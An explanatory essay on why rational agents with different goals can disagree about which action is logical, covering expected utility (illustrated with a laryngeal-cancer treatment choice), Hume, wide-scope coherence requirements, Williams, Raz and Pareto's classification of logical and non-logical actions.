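# Why rational agents with different goals can disagree about which action is logical

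## What it means to call an action logical

People call an action logical when it makes sense as a way of achieving a goal. If a traveller wants to arrive early, taking the fast train is logical and knowingly taking the slow one is not. Philosophers call this instrumental rationality, which means taking suitable means to one's goals. It has little to do with logic in the strict sense, the study of which conclusions follow from which premises. Because instrumental rationality depends on the goals of the agent, the person who acts, the same action can be logical for one person and illogical for another, even when both know the same facts and neither reasons badly.

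A private assessment is the agent's own judgment of an act, based on her goals and information. A third-party assessment is someone else's judgment of the same act, which may rest on different goals, information or standards. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much the agent's goals should determine both judgments. Some hold that we can use reason to assess only means and coherence, never ultimate goals. Others also require that a better-informed observer find the means suited to the goal. Still others hold that some goals are contrary to reason, however skilfully a person pursues them.

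### Goals and means

A goal, called an "end" in older texts, is what an agent wants to bring about for its own sake. A means is an action that helps to bring a goal about, even if it has only some chance of helping. It can help in several ways. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), flicking a switch causes a room to light up, playing one measure forms part of playing a sonata, and registering for a conference meets a condition for attending it. The same activity can be a goal for one person and a means for another. If one person sings for the sake of singing and another sings to pay the rent, a throat disease threatens the first person's goal but the second person's means.

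Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to do nothing. This kind of irrationality requires that a person intend a goal, believe that she will reach it only if she now intends a certain means, and still not intend that means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly does not meet these conditions if she plans to go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth, and knows that it will hurt, need not intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Joseph Raz with observing that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.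 If he is right, an onlooker who calls a stranger's act illogical is usually objecting to something other than this incoherence.

### Coherence and reasons

The question "What would it be rational for her to do?" can be about coherence, meaning how well her goals, beliefs, intentions and choices fit together, or about what she has reason to do. A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not the agent is coherent. Many philosophers now call coherence "structural" rationality and distinguish it from "substantive" rationality. In *Fitting Things Together*, a review of a book by Alex Worsnip, Way (2022) explains substantive rationality as responding correctly to reasons.

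The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* illustrates incoherence with a shopper who intends to buy groceries today, believes that she must get on her bicycle now to do so, and does not intend to get on it. Her attitudes conflict regardless of what the groceries are worth. A man who bets his life savings on a horse race may have no such conflict. People who call him irrational mean that he has strong reasons not to bet.

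The two readings often give the same answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects cases in which they do not. In one, a woman wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Mixing it with tonic fits her desires and beliefs, but if reasons depend on the facts, she has no reason to do it. In another, a madman wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing it fits his desires and beliefs too, and he is not mistaken about the facts. Philosophers who derive reasons from an agent's strongest desires have to say that he ought to press the button, while those who derive reasons from what has value independently of anyone's desires can deny it.

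Coherence can be judged more or less broadly. Suppose a man wants health more than anything but intends, out of habit, to smoke. Lighting a cigarette fits that intention but not his strongest desire, so he is coherent locally but incoherent overall. An observer who sees only the lighter and the cigarette won't notice the incoherence.

The petrol case leaves open which information determines the woman's reasons. It could be her own evidence, her adviser's, that of whoever later judges the advice, or all the relevant facts, known or not. A bystander who saw the bottle being filled will say that she ought not to drink. If her reasons depend on her own evidence, and the label reads "gin", she has good reason to drink. The bystander and someone defending the woman could therefore disagree about what she has reason to do while agreeing on all the facts about the bottle.

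A reason to pursue a goal is not automatically a reason to take every means to it. Way points out that a person ought not to take a wicked or crazy means, even if it serves a goal of hers. In an example philosophers have used, a reformer has reason to improve college policy but needs a unanimous vote, which he could get only by killing the old don who resists every change. Many would say that he has no reason at all to kill the don. Another reply is that if improving the policy requires murder, then it is not true that he ought to improve it.

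### Utility and expected utility

Means also differ in how likely they are to work. In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate who is invited to review a book. He cannot review it without accepting, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review. Professor Dispatch has the same invitation and will very probably write the review if he accepts. Accepting is a necessary means for both men, but Dispatch plausibly has more reason to accept. An account of logical action therefore has to consider chances, and decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, represents them with numbers.

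Utility is a number that represents how strongly an agent prefers an outcome; it says nothing about what she should prefer. Bentham and Mill used the word for pleasure or happiness, but most decision theorists no longer do. Utility need not track self-interest either. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on lavish dinners assigns the gift the higher utility. The expected utility (EU) of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

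EU(act) = Σ probability(outcome, given the act) × utility(outcome)

Under expected utility theory, a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on its rivals, still calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, considers a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she assigns 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet, taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth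 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Two walkers with these utilities agree about the weather and rank the outcomes in the same order, but they should act differently because the distances between the outcomes matter as well as their order.

Rational agents can disagree about which action is logical because of their circumstances as well as their tastes. In 1738, Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. He argued that a rich man may sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats and a pauper may not, because each further ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Their choices can therefore differ even if both men want money for the same purposes.

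Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure how much an agent prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holidays, which an agent ranks from worst to best as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the agent finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

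The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like using Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the method cannot be used to compare one person's utilities with another's. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 3/4 even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other merely considers it the least bad option.

### Surgery or radiation

A choice between two treatments for throat cancer brings these pieces together. The numbers are illustrative. Surgery gives a patient a 0.6 chance of survival and costs her her natural voice. Radiation preserves the voice and gives a 0.4 chance of survival. Set death at 0 and survival with the voice at 1, and let v stand for the utility of survival without it. Then:

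- Surgery: 0.6 × v + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6v
- Radiation: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

The two treatments are equally good when 0.6v = 0.4, or v = 2/3. Judged by her own values, a patient does better with surgery if her v is above 2/3 and with radiation if it is below.

A singer with v = 0.5 considers life without her voice exactly as good as a coin toss between full recovery and death. Surgery is worth 0.30 to her and radiation 0.40, so she chooses radiation. An accountant with v = 0.9 gets 0.54 from surgery and 0.40 from radiation, so she chooses surgery. They accept the same survival figures and follow the same rule. Each choice is consistent with the preferences of the person making it, and each would have acted against her own preferences if she had chosen the other treatment.

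The figures 0.5 and 0.9 show only where each woman places life without a voice between her own death and her own full recovery, so they do not show that the singer would suffer more than the accountant.

### How an observer comes to a different verdict

Suppose an observer hears of the singer's choice and thinks she should have had the surgery. Her decision depended on her goals, her information and her rule for choosing, and changing any one of them is enough to lead to the observer's conclusion instead. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately.

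| Assessment | Surgery | Radiation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The singer's own | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.40 | Radiation |
| Different goals: the observer applies his own v of 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| Different information: surgical survival is really 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.40 | Surgery |
| Different standards: the observer squares each chance of survival | 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.16 | Surgery |

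An observer who replaces her 0.5 with his own 0.9 has worked out what he would do if he had her disease. His figure gives her no reason to change her mind unless it leads her to suspect that she has misjudged what life without a voice would be like.

The case is different if he knows that surgical survival is really 0.9, perhaps because her figures are out of date. He can then correct her facts without changing her goals, and if she believes him, she will switch to surgery and be glad he told her. Until he does, radiation remains the coherent choice for her, just as drinking was for the woman with the bottle of petrol. Better information will not change every patient's choice. With surgical survival at 0.9, the turning point falls to 4/9, so a patient with v = 0.4 would still choose radiation.

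The observer might also accept both her goals and her figures but weigh the chances by a different rule. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a cautious agent weights benefits that come only if things go well by less than their chance of occurring. A simple version squares the chances, which lowers the value of the treatment with the lower chance of survival by a larger proportion.

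The disagreement in this last case depends on the observer using the singer's 0.5 unchanged. If he reinterpreted her answer about the coin toss by his own rule, he would put v at 0.5² = 0.25, surgery would be worth only 0.09 against 0.16 for the alternative, and he would agree with her. Some apparent differences of standard are also differences of goal. A doctor who always recommends the treatment with the best chance of survival seems to follow a rule of his own, but his rule gives the same advice as v = 1, which assumes on the patient's behalf that the voice is worth nothing.

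### The study behind the example

The survival figures are roughly those in *Speech and survival* (McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker, 1981), a study of stage T3 cancer of the larynx, in which the tumour has immobilised the vocal cords without spreading to neighbouring structures. At the time, about 60% of patients survived for three years after surgeons removed the larynx, but they lost normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, and 30 to 40% survived as long. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 middle and upper managers, about how they valued length of life and keeping their voice, and analysed the answers using expected utility. About 20% of the volunteers would choose radiation to keep their speech.

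The range in the radiation figure is wide enough to affect the singer's preference. If survival after radiation is 0.3 instead of 0.4, the turning point in the simplified example drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and the singer no longer prefers either treatment.

Seven people out of 37 are enough to show that preferences differ on this question, but too few to estimate in what proportion. Wise, Fried and colleagues (1982) objected in *Speech and Survival*, correspondence in the same journal, that none of the volunteers had the disease. People with cancer are often anxious or depressed, which will affect how they decide.

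Later work gives the objection some support. In *Treatment Priorities in Patients With a History of Laryngeal Cancer*, Upton, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked 151 treated patients to choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments, then estimated how much each feature affected their choices. Swallowing accounted for 25.7% of the weight, lifespan for 21.5% and voice for 9.2%. In an earlier survey of healthy people, voice had come second, after lifespan. Healthy volunteers may well overrate the importance of voice, though the researchers warn against comparing the two surveys directly, and patients who had died of the disease could not take part.

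The finding that preferences divide, however, has held up. Hamilton, Bins and colleagues (2015), in *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer*, asked 114 participants to rank descriptions of life after each treatment; 62% preferred chemotherapy with radiation and 38% preferred removal of the larynx. On average, participants wanted 2.1 extra years of survival before they would switch to the other treatment. The utilities depended more on how well the patient functioned afterwards than on the treatment. A good result scored 0.64 after chemotherapy with radiation and 0.56 after surgery, while a poor result scored about 0.33 after either.

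The steep trade-off between voice and survival that McNeil and her colleagues put to their volunteers is out of date, so none of this is advice for patients today. A 1991 trial established larynx-preserving treatment as an acceptable alternative to surgery for advanced disease, and according to Upton and colleagues, patients with T3 tumours may now have equally good cancer outcomes with either treatment.

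*Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997) compared the answers of 46 patients who had lost the larynx with those of 13 health care providers. Twenty percent of the patients would have given up some life expectancy to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, but 46% of the providers believed that their patients would. Many of the providers misjudged what their patients wanted, even though they knew more about the medicine. The size of the error is uncertain because 46% of 13 is six people, and because the patients answered after the operation, when some may have come to terms with the loss.

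## The view that reason judges means and never goals

Instrumentalism is the view that practical reason judges only means and coherence, never ultimate goals. An instrumentalist can tell someone that her plan will fail or that two of her plans conflict, but not that her ultimate goal is irrational. The health care providers who overestimated how many patients would trade years of life to keep their voice were mistaken about those patients. Instrumentalists think the patients could not have made a comparable mistake in wanting what they ultimately wanted.

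Much of this view's appeal is that it assumes little. Almost everyone accepts that a person who wants to catch a train, and knows when it leaves, should be at the station by then. There is no such agreement about what people should ultimately want, and it is hard to say what evidence would produce it. The view also suits philosophers who hope to explain "ought" in terms of natural facts. One such project explains "ought" through desires, aversions and similar states, and Finlay (2023), in *Against All Reason?*, traces it to Hume.

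### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued against the common opinion that reason and passion compete to control us and that reason ought to win. By "passion" he meant any emotion or desire, including calm ones.

Hume argued that some reasoning concerns relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and that arithmetic alone moves nobody to act. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know how much he owes. Other reasoning concerns causes and effects, but learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to a person who cares about neither. He concluded that reasoning can direct an impulse but cannot supply one. He added that reasoning alone cannot hold back an impulse either, since only a contrary impulse can do that.

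Hume's other argument is that a passion cannot be contrary to reason because it cannot be false. He thought that only what can be false can be contrary to reason. A belief represents the world, and it is false if the world is otherwise. According to Hume, a passion represents nothing. He wrote that when he is angry, his anger no more refers to some other object than his being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

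Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man dreads a burglar who isn't there. Or the person may misjudge causes and effects and choose means that are insufficient for his goal. In both cases the passion ends as soon as he sees the error. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it is not. Without such an error, Hume held, a preference is not contrary to reason, even if a man would rather see the whole world perish than scratch his finger, or would accept total ruin to spare a stranger the least discomfort.

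People often feel that reason conflicts with their desires. Hume thought that some desires, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are calm, and that we mistake them for reason because they disturb us so little. If he is right, a friend who urges a gambler to be reasonable is siding with one of the gambler's desires against another.

The argument from truth assumes that reason only discovers truth and falsehood. Someone who thinks that people can want things for good or bad reasons can agree that desires are neither true nor false and still hold that reason can judge them. A person may be terrified of a spider she knows is harmless. Most people would call her fear unreasonable, but since she has no false belief, Hume would have to call it merely an unusual passion.

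### Whether Hume accepted a norm for means

Hume himself may not have been an instrumentalist. In the passage about the scratched finger, he added that even when a false judgment accompanies a passion, strictly speaking, only the judgment is unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who intends to stay on the 95 North because he wrongly believes it leads to Memphis. On Hume's account, the driver's belief about the road is at fault, and his intention to stay on it is not itself contrary to reason.

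Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Elijah Millgram, conclude that Hume recognised no norms of practical reason, even for means. Kieran Setiya has argued against this reading. According to Finlay, the only genuine practical reason in Hume is theoretical reason used to serve desire, for instance by calculating which means will lead to a goal.

Two kinds of case show that being irrational is different from having a false belief. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that the open window is his only escape. He sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He is plainly irrational, although he believes nothing false. The driver heading for Memphis has a false belief, but his intentions fit together and he is not being irrational.

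Modern instrumentalists need a norm of coherence that Hume may not have accepted. Many would also reject his remark that a person can prefer what she acknowledges is her lesser good without going against reason. If a person's reasons come from her strongest desires taken together, she has a reason not to choose her own ruin when those desires oppose it.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

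Decision theorists state the demand for coherence mathematically. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), to which they added a proof in 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences between lotteries, each of which gives every outcome some probability. Modern textbooks usually list four axioms for such preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
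- Transitivity: if she likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, she likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some mixture of L and N that she finds exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if she prefers L to M, she also prefers a given chance of L, with N otherwise, to the same chance of M, with N otherwise.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that

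she likes L at least as much as M if and only if Σ L(x)u(x) ≥ Σ M(x)u(x),

where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome x. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit.

The utilities are derived from the agent's preferences, so nobody can use the utilities to justify those preferences. The theorem also doesn't restrict which outcomes she ranks highest.

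Even the man who would rather lose the world than have his finger scratched can satisfy all four axioms. Suppose he assigns 10 to keeping both the world and an unscratched finger, 5 to the destruction of the world, and 0 to the scratch. His only alternative to the world's destruction is a gamble with a 0.4 chance of keeping both and a 0.6 chance of the scratch. The gamble is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 to him, which is less than 5, so he must refuse it. A decision theorist could call him inconsistent if he accepted, but not for preferring the world's destruction to the scratch.

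Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, give a more ordinary example. They write that the mathematical properties economists require of a utility function cannot imply that failing to save for retirement is irrational. Those properties restrict the form of preferences but not their content. A man who cares only about this year's pleasures may be just as consistent as a neighbour who saves half her salary. His failure to save would be inconsistent only if he preferred a secure old age to everything he would have to give up for it.

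Gilboa and his colleagues defend requiring so little of preferences because it avoids murky and possibly endless arguments about the true nature of rationality, and because it lets economists apply the same theory to many kinds of behaviour. They object, however, when economists require equally little of beliefs. They imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he correctly updates his beliefs and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to understand him. He may satisfy all the usual axioms and still be delusional. People may like or dislike the smell of tobacco, but they cannot rationally believe that smoking carries no health risk. An instrumentalist who wants to criticise such beliefs needs to require more of them than consistency.

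The theorem also supports instrumentalism less than it first appears to. It shows that people with very different goals can all be consistent. To conclude that no goal is irrational, an instrumentalist also has to assume that rationality requires nothing beyond consistency, which the theorem does not establish. The economist Maurice Allais simply asserted that, consistency aside, "ends are completely arbitrary" (quoted in Kim, *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*). Kim doubts that coherence is enough, because people often construct their preferences only when someone asks for them. There is a further dispute about whether everyone who violates the axioms has made a mistake.

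### Three ways out of incoherence

The axioms concern preferences. Philosophers usually discuss a simpler requirement about intentions, the one that the man on the windowsill violates. In a form close to the one that Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, uses, it can be written as follows:

Rationality requires that if you intend a goal and believe you will achieve it only if you intend a particular means, you intend that means.

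Brunero gives the example of a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and believes he must intend to register online in order to race, but does not intend to register. People need time to adjust their intentions, so he may deserve a grace period. That period is over if his friends have long been pointing out the problem and registration is about to close.

The swimmer can become coherent by forming the intention to register, giving up the race, or no longer believing that he has to register. The brackets allow all three because they place the whole "if" sentence inside what rationality requires, which philosophers call the wide-scope reading. On the narrow-scope reading, once the swimmer has the goal and the belief, rationality requires him to intend to register.

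The difference matters most when the goal is bad. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will succeed only if he intends to kill his rival. If we ought to do whatever rationality requires, then on the narrow-scope reading he ought to intend the murder, simply because he has that goal and that belief. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. On the wide-scope reading, he can meet the requirement by giving up his goal. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* is one of the papers that support this reading.

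Critics of wide-scoping raise the symmetry objection, which holds that the three ways out are not equally rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* explains that giving up the belief about the means seems less rational than taking the means or dropping the goal. Dropping the goal may also look more like escaping the requirement than complying with it.

A defender can answer that the requirement only rules out a combination of attitudes, and that other standards explain why some ways of avoiding that combination are worse than others. If the swimmer has read the rules, he would have to ignore his evidence to stop believing that he must register. This explains what is wrong with dropping the belief, but not why dropping the goal feels like an escape. An instrumentalist may be content to leave that feeling unexplained, since he has no general standard that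 favors keeping one's goals.

The problem is harder if the ruler can change neither his ambition nor his belief, because he can then be coherent only by intending the murder. If he ought to be coherent, and ought to do whatever that requires, then he ought to intend the murder. The philosopher Michael Bratman replies that we have reason to be coherent only because we have reason to govern ourselves, and that a ruler who cannot revise his ambition is no longer governing himself in that respect. Bratman accepts that the ruler would then be irrational but have no reason to stop being irrational.

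### What a critic can demand

Suppose a ruler wants to stay in power and believes that this requires murdering his rival, but does not intend the murder. A critic who detests his ambition can correctly call him incoherent. She cannot infer from this alone that he should give up power, just as his henchmen cannot infer that he should kill his rival. Coherence requires only that he intend the murder, give up his goal or revise his belief.

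A critic may try to persuade a ruler that murdering a rival would be irrational. If she has evidence that the rival is harmless, she can challenge the ruler's belief that he is a threat. If the ruler wants his subjects to love him, she can point out that the murder would lose him their affection. An instrumentalist would accept both arguments because they rely on the facts and on the ruler's own goals. But if she appeals to the wrongness of murder, and none of the ruler's desires gives him any reason to care, the instrumentalist will say that she is no longer criticising his rationality.

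Becoming coherent can even make a person worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employee who intends to kill her boss and knows she ought to give up that intention, but instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. She now intends the means to her goal, but she is acting against her own judgment of what she ought to do.

The critic also has to show that the agent is incoherent. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise*, Raz (2005) describes a smoker who has failed to quit several times and now believes that stopping all at once is the only plan that will work. He is still smoking because he is working up the nerve to quit. Raz argues that he is not yet irrational, even though he has not formed the intention to follow the one plan he believes his goal requires, because building up his resolve may help him succeed.

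### Williams and the correction of false beliefs

In his essay "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), the philosopher Bernard Williams uses the case of a woman who mistakes petrol for gin and decides to mix it with tonic. Her decision is coherent given her belief, so a bystander can't fault it under the means-end requirement. Williams used the case to explain how someone can be wrong about her reasons without having the wrong goals.

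Bernard Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. He called such reasons internal. A desire that depends on a false belief does not provide a reason, so a woman who wants to drink petrol only because she thinks it is gin has no reason to drink it.

She can also have a reason she does not know about. If there is real gin in the next cupboard, she has a reason to look there. A bystander who tells her about the petrol and the gin appeals only to a goal she already has.

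Williams thought deliberation could do more than find means to a person's goals. A person may work out how to fit two projects into one weekend, decide which of two conflicting desires matters more to her, or imagine an outcome vividly and find that she no longer wants it. Williams therefore counts as an instrumentalist only in a broad sense, since deliberation must begin with the person's existing motives but can change some of them.

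Williams illustrated the limits of this kind of criticism with Owen Wingrave, a character from a Henry James story. Owen's family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life and has no desire that joining would serve. If they mean that he has a reason regardless of his motives, they are claiming what Williams called an external reason, and Williams doubted that such claims are ever true. He accepted that we can call people cruel, selfish or inconsiderate when they ignore what we think they should do, but he denied that this shows they are irrational.

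Like other philosophers who derive reasons from desires, Williams must accept that the madman who wants a nuclear war has a reason to press the button, unless sound deliberation from his other motives would lead him to give up that desire. Williams can condemn the madman in many other ways but cannot say he is overlooking a reason not to press it.

### Mises and the point at which criticism stops

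The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in *Human Action* (1949) that all human action is rational, which makes the phrase "rational action" redundant. He understood action, as opposed to the body's involuntary reactions, as an attempt to replace a less satisfactory state of affairs with a more satisfactory one, and he held that nobody can judge another person's ultimate goals. An action that fails is still an attempt to reach a goal. Mises wrote that doctors who had treated cancer a century earlier by methods that later doctors rejected were badly informed and ineffective, but not irrational.

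Mises meant this as a point about method, because he wanted economists to study how people pursue their goals without first approving or disapproving of those goals. As an account of rationality, however, it means we could not call any deliberate action irrational. The woman who drinks petrol is rational, and so is the man singing on the windowsill, as long as he stays there on purpose. Mises would say that the man must prefer singing to escaping at that moment.

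A similar conclusion follows if people cannot, by definition, be incoherent about means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finlay is among the philosophers who defend the view that a person who does not intend what she believes to be the necessary means does not really intend the goal. This is plausible for simple goals. In *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) observes that if he does not reach for the glass on his desk, it is doubtful that he has the goal of drinking from it now. Even here, he thinks, part of the evidence is that he feels no conflict or guilt. Most goals are more complex and are evident in a range of attitudes and actions over a long time. A person can therefore keep a goal while failing to pursue it, and some of these failures are irrational.

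Donald Hubin, in *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, discusses the worry that instrumentalism in general is too accommodating. He compares instrumentalism to the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who commands only what would happen anyway. Instrumentalists can answer that people sometimes fail by the standard of their own goals, as the man on the windowsill did. This answer requires some evidence of what people want besides what they do, because if every act revealed a goal that justified it, no one could fail.

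### Dreier's argument from the tortoise

James Dreier has defended instrumentalism with an argument adapted from Lewis Carroll. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), Carroll imagined a tortoise who accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

The tortoise will not accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts it and still refuses to accept Z. Achilles can keep adding premises that connect all the earlier ones to Z, but the tortoise can accept each of them and still refuse Z. To reach Z, the tortoise has to draw an inference, which he can't do just by accepting more premises.

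The same problem arises with someone who never moves from goals to means. Suppose the swimmer wants to race and accepts that he must register, but does nothing. We might persuade him to adopt the goal of being instrumentally rational, but he would then have to take the means to that goal too, which he fails to do. Dreier concludes that a person must already accept instrumental rationality before anyone can give him a reason for anything. He infers that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental.

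The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person may need to be able to reason from goals to means in order to act on any reason, but it does not follow that all his reasons come from his goals. Similarly, a person may need to be able to see in order to read a warning sign, but the danger that gives him a reason to stop does not depend on his eyesight.

In a related reply, the philosopher Troy Jollimore argues that the tortoise may have a reason to believe Z even if he will never infer it. The tortoise's acceptance of A and B, or simply the available evidence, may provide that reason. If reasons for belief do not depend on his willingness to infer, Dreier needs a further argument to show that reasons for action depend on a person's desires.

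Peter Railton draws a different lesson from the regress. He argues that a sceptic who asks why she should be practically rational is asking whether it would advance her goals, and so is already committed to instrumental rationality. She cannot dismiss this commitment as one more goal, because adding a goal would only restart the regress. According to the encyclopedia, which cites Ralph Wedgwood, she may instead treat the commitment as a capacity she has and still ask why she should use it. The regress is a good argument that instrumental reasoning is indispensable, but it does not show that all reasons are instrumental.

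### Raz's objection

Joseph Raz argued that there is no distinctive kind of instrumental rationality for instrumentalists to defend. He separated the reasons we have to take the means to our ends from what goes wrong when we fail to take them, though philosophers often discuss the two together.

Raz argued that reasons to take means come from the value of what those means help bring about. He imagined a mother, Annabel, who cares only about her career and does not have the goal of feeding her two-year-old. She still has a reason to feed the child, and therefore a reason to buy food. But a would-be murderer does not gain a reason to buy poison by deciding to kill someone. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, also finds it incredible that adopting a goal could by itself create a reason to pursue it, although he disagrees with Raz about other matters.

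A murderer who wants to kill his victim but keeps forgetting to buy the poison does seem irrational. Raz explained this as a malfunction in the murderer's ability to act effectively. He has failed as an agent, even though the outcome is better than if he had remembered.

Raz then argued that the same malfunctions affect the choice of goals. A teacher who cares about teaching well, and believes that this requires detailed comments on essays, may be too weak-willed to write them. Another may believe that he ought to care about teaching well but be too weak-willed to care. Chronic indecision can stop people from adopting goals as well as from pursuing them. Raz saw no reason to think that different standards apply to means and goals. He thought philosophers who find values hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world were tempted to treat instrumental rationality as separate and less mysterious.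 The idea that it is separate also arises because some animals pursue goals without being able to reason about which goals to have.

An instrumentalist can resist part of this argument, because Raz assumed from the start that some reasons do not depend on anyone's goals. An instrumentalist will deny that Annabel has a reason to feed her child if doing so would serve nothing she wants. In his reply to critics, Raz listed Sobel (2005), the author of *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, among those who rejected the claim that having a goal provides no reason to pursue it.

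The comparison between the two teachers is harder to dismiss. The teacher who does not care about what he believes he ought to care about is at odds with himself, even though he has not failed to take any means to his goals. Instrumentalists can call this incoherence and still hold that no one can criticise a coherent person's ultimate goals. But they must then give up the stronger claim that practical rationality consists only of taking means to goals. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard makes the more radical criticism that there can be no requirement to take means unless there are also principles for adopting goals.

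Later philosophers have mostly treated Raz's objection as part of a larger question. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, his doubts turned out to be special cases of doubts about whether anyone has reason to be coherent at all. Most philosophers now agree that if coherence has any basic requirements, one of them is to take the means to one's goals.

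## The view that an informed observer must agree

A coherent person can still be badly mistaken, as the woman who mixed petrol with tonic was. The Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto proposed a stricter standard than coherence in a 1916 treatise, later published in English as *The Mind and Society*. He called an action logical only if both the agent and people who know more would judge that its means suit its goal.

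### Pareto's classification

Pareto distinguished how an action appears to someone (its subjective side) from how it really is (its objective side). In his main example, Greek sailors row and also sacrifice to Poseidon, the god of the sea, believing that both will help them have a good voyage. Rowing does move the ship, but as far as anyone now knows, the sacrifice makes no difference. Pareto therefore called the rowing logical and the sacrifice non-logical.

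He warned that "non-logical" does not mean "illogical", since the sailors may reason well from their beliefs. He also classified the elements of actions rather than whole actions, as a chemist classifies pure substances even though most substances in nature are mixtures. A single voyage can therefore contain both logical and non-logical elements.

Pareto recognised one class of logical actions and four kinds, or genera, of non-logical ones:

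| Kind of action | Does it suit a real result? | Does it suit a goal in the agent's eyes? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Yes | Yes, the same one | Rowing to move a ship |
| Non-logical, genus 1 | No | No | Keeping a river mouth clean because a rule says so |
| Non-logical, genus 2 | No | Yes | Sacrificing to Poseidon for a safe voyage |
| Non-logical, genus 3 | Yes | No | Keeping a spring clean because a rule says so |
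| Non-logical, genus 4 | Yes | Yes, a different one | Postponing an assembly because of signs from the gods |

The rules about water come from the Greek poet Hesiod, who told people not to relieve themselves in springs or where rivers enter the sea. Pareto saw no purpose in the rule about river mouths. The rule about springs prevents the spread of certain diseases, though Hesiod may not have known this. Pareto thought animal instinct provides the purest examples of useful behaviour without a purpose. Certain nectar-eating wasps, for example, sting other insects and store them alive as food for larvae that the mothers will never see.

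Pareto found few human actions without a purpose because people readily supply one. Hesiod, for example, told travellers to pray and wash their hands before crossing a river. Pareto would have put the washing in genus 1 if Hesiod had stopped there. But Hesiod added that the gods punish those who don't wash, which gives the traveller a goal and moves the same washing to genus 2.

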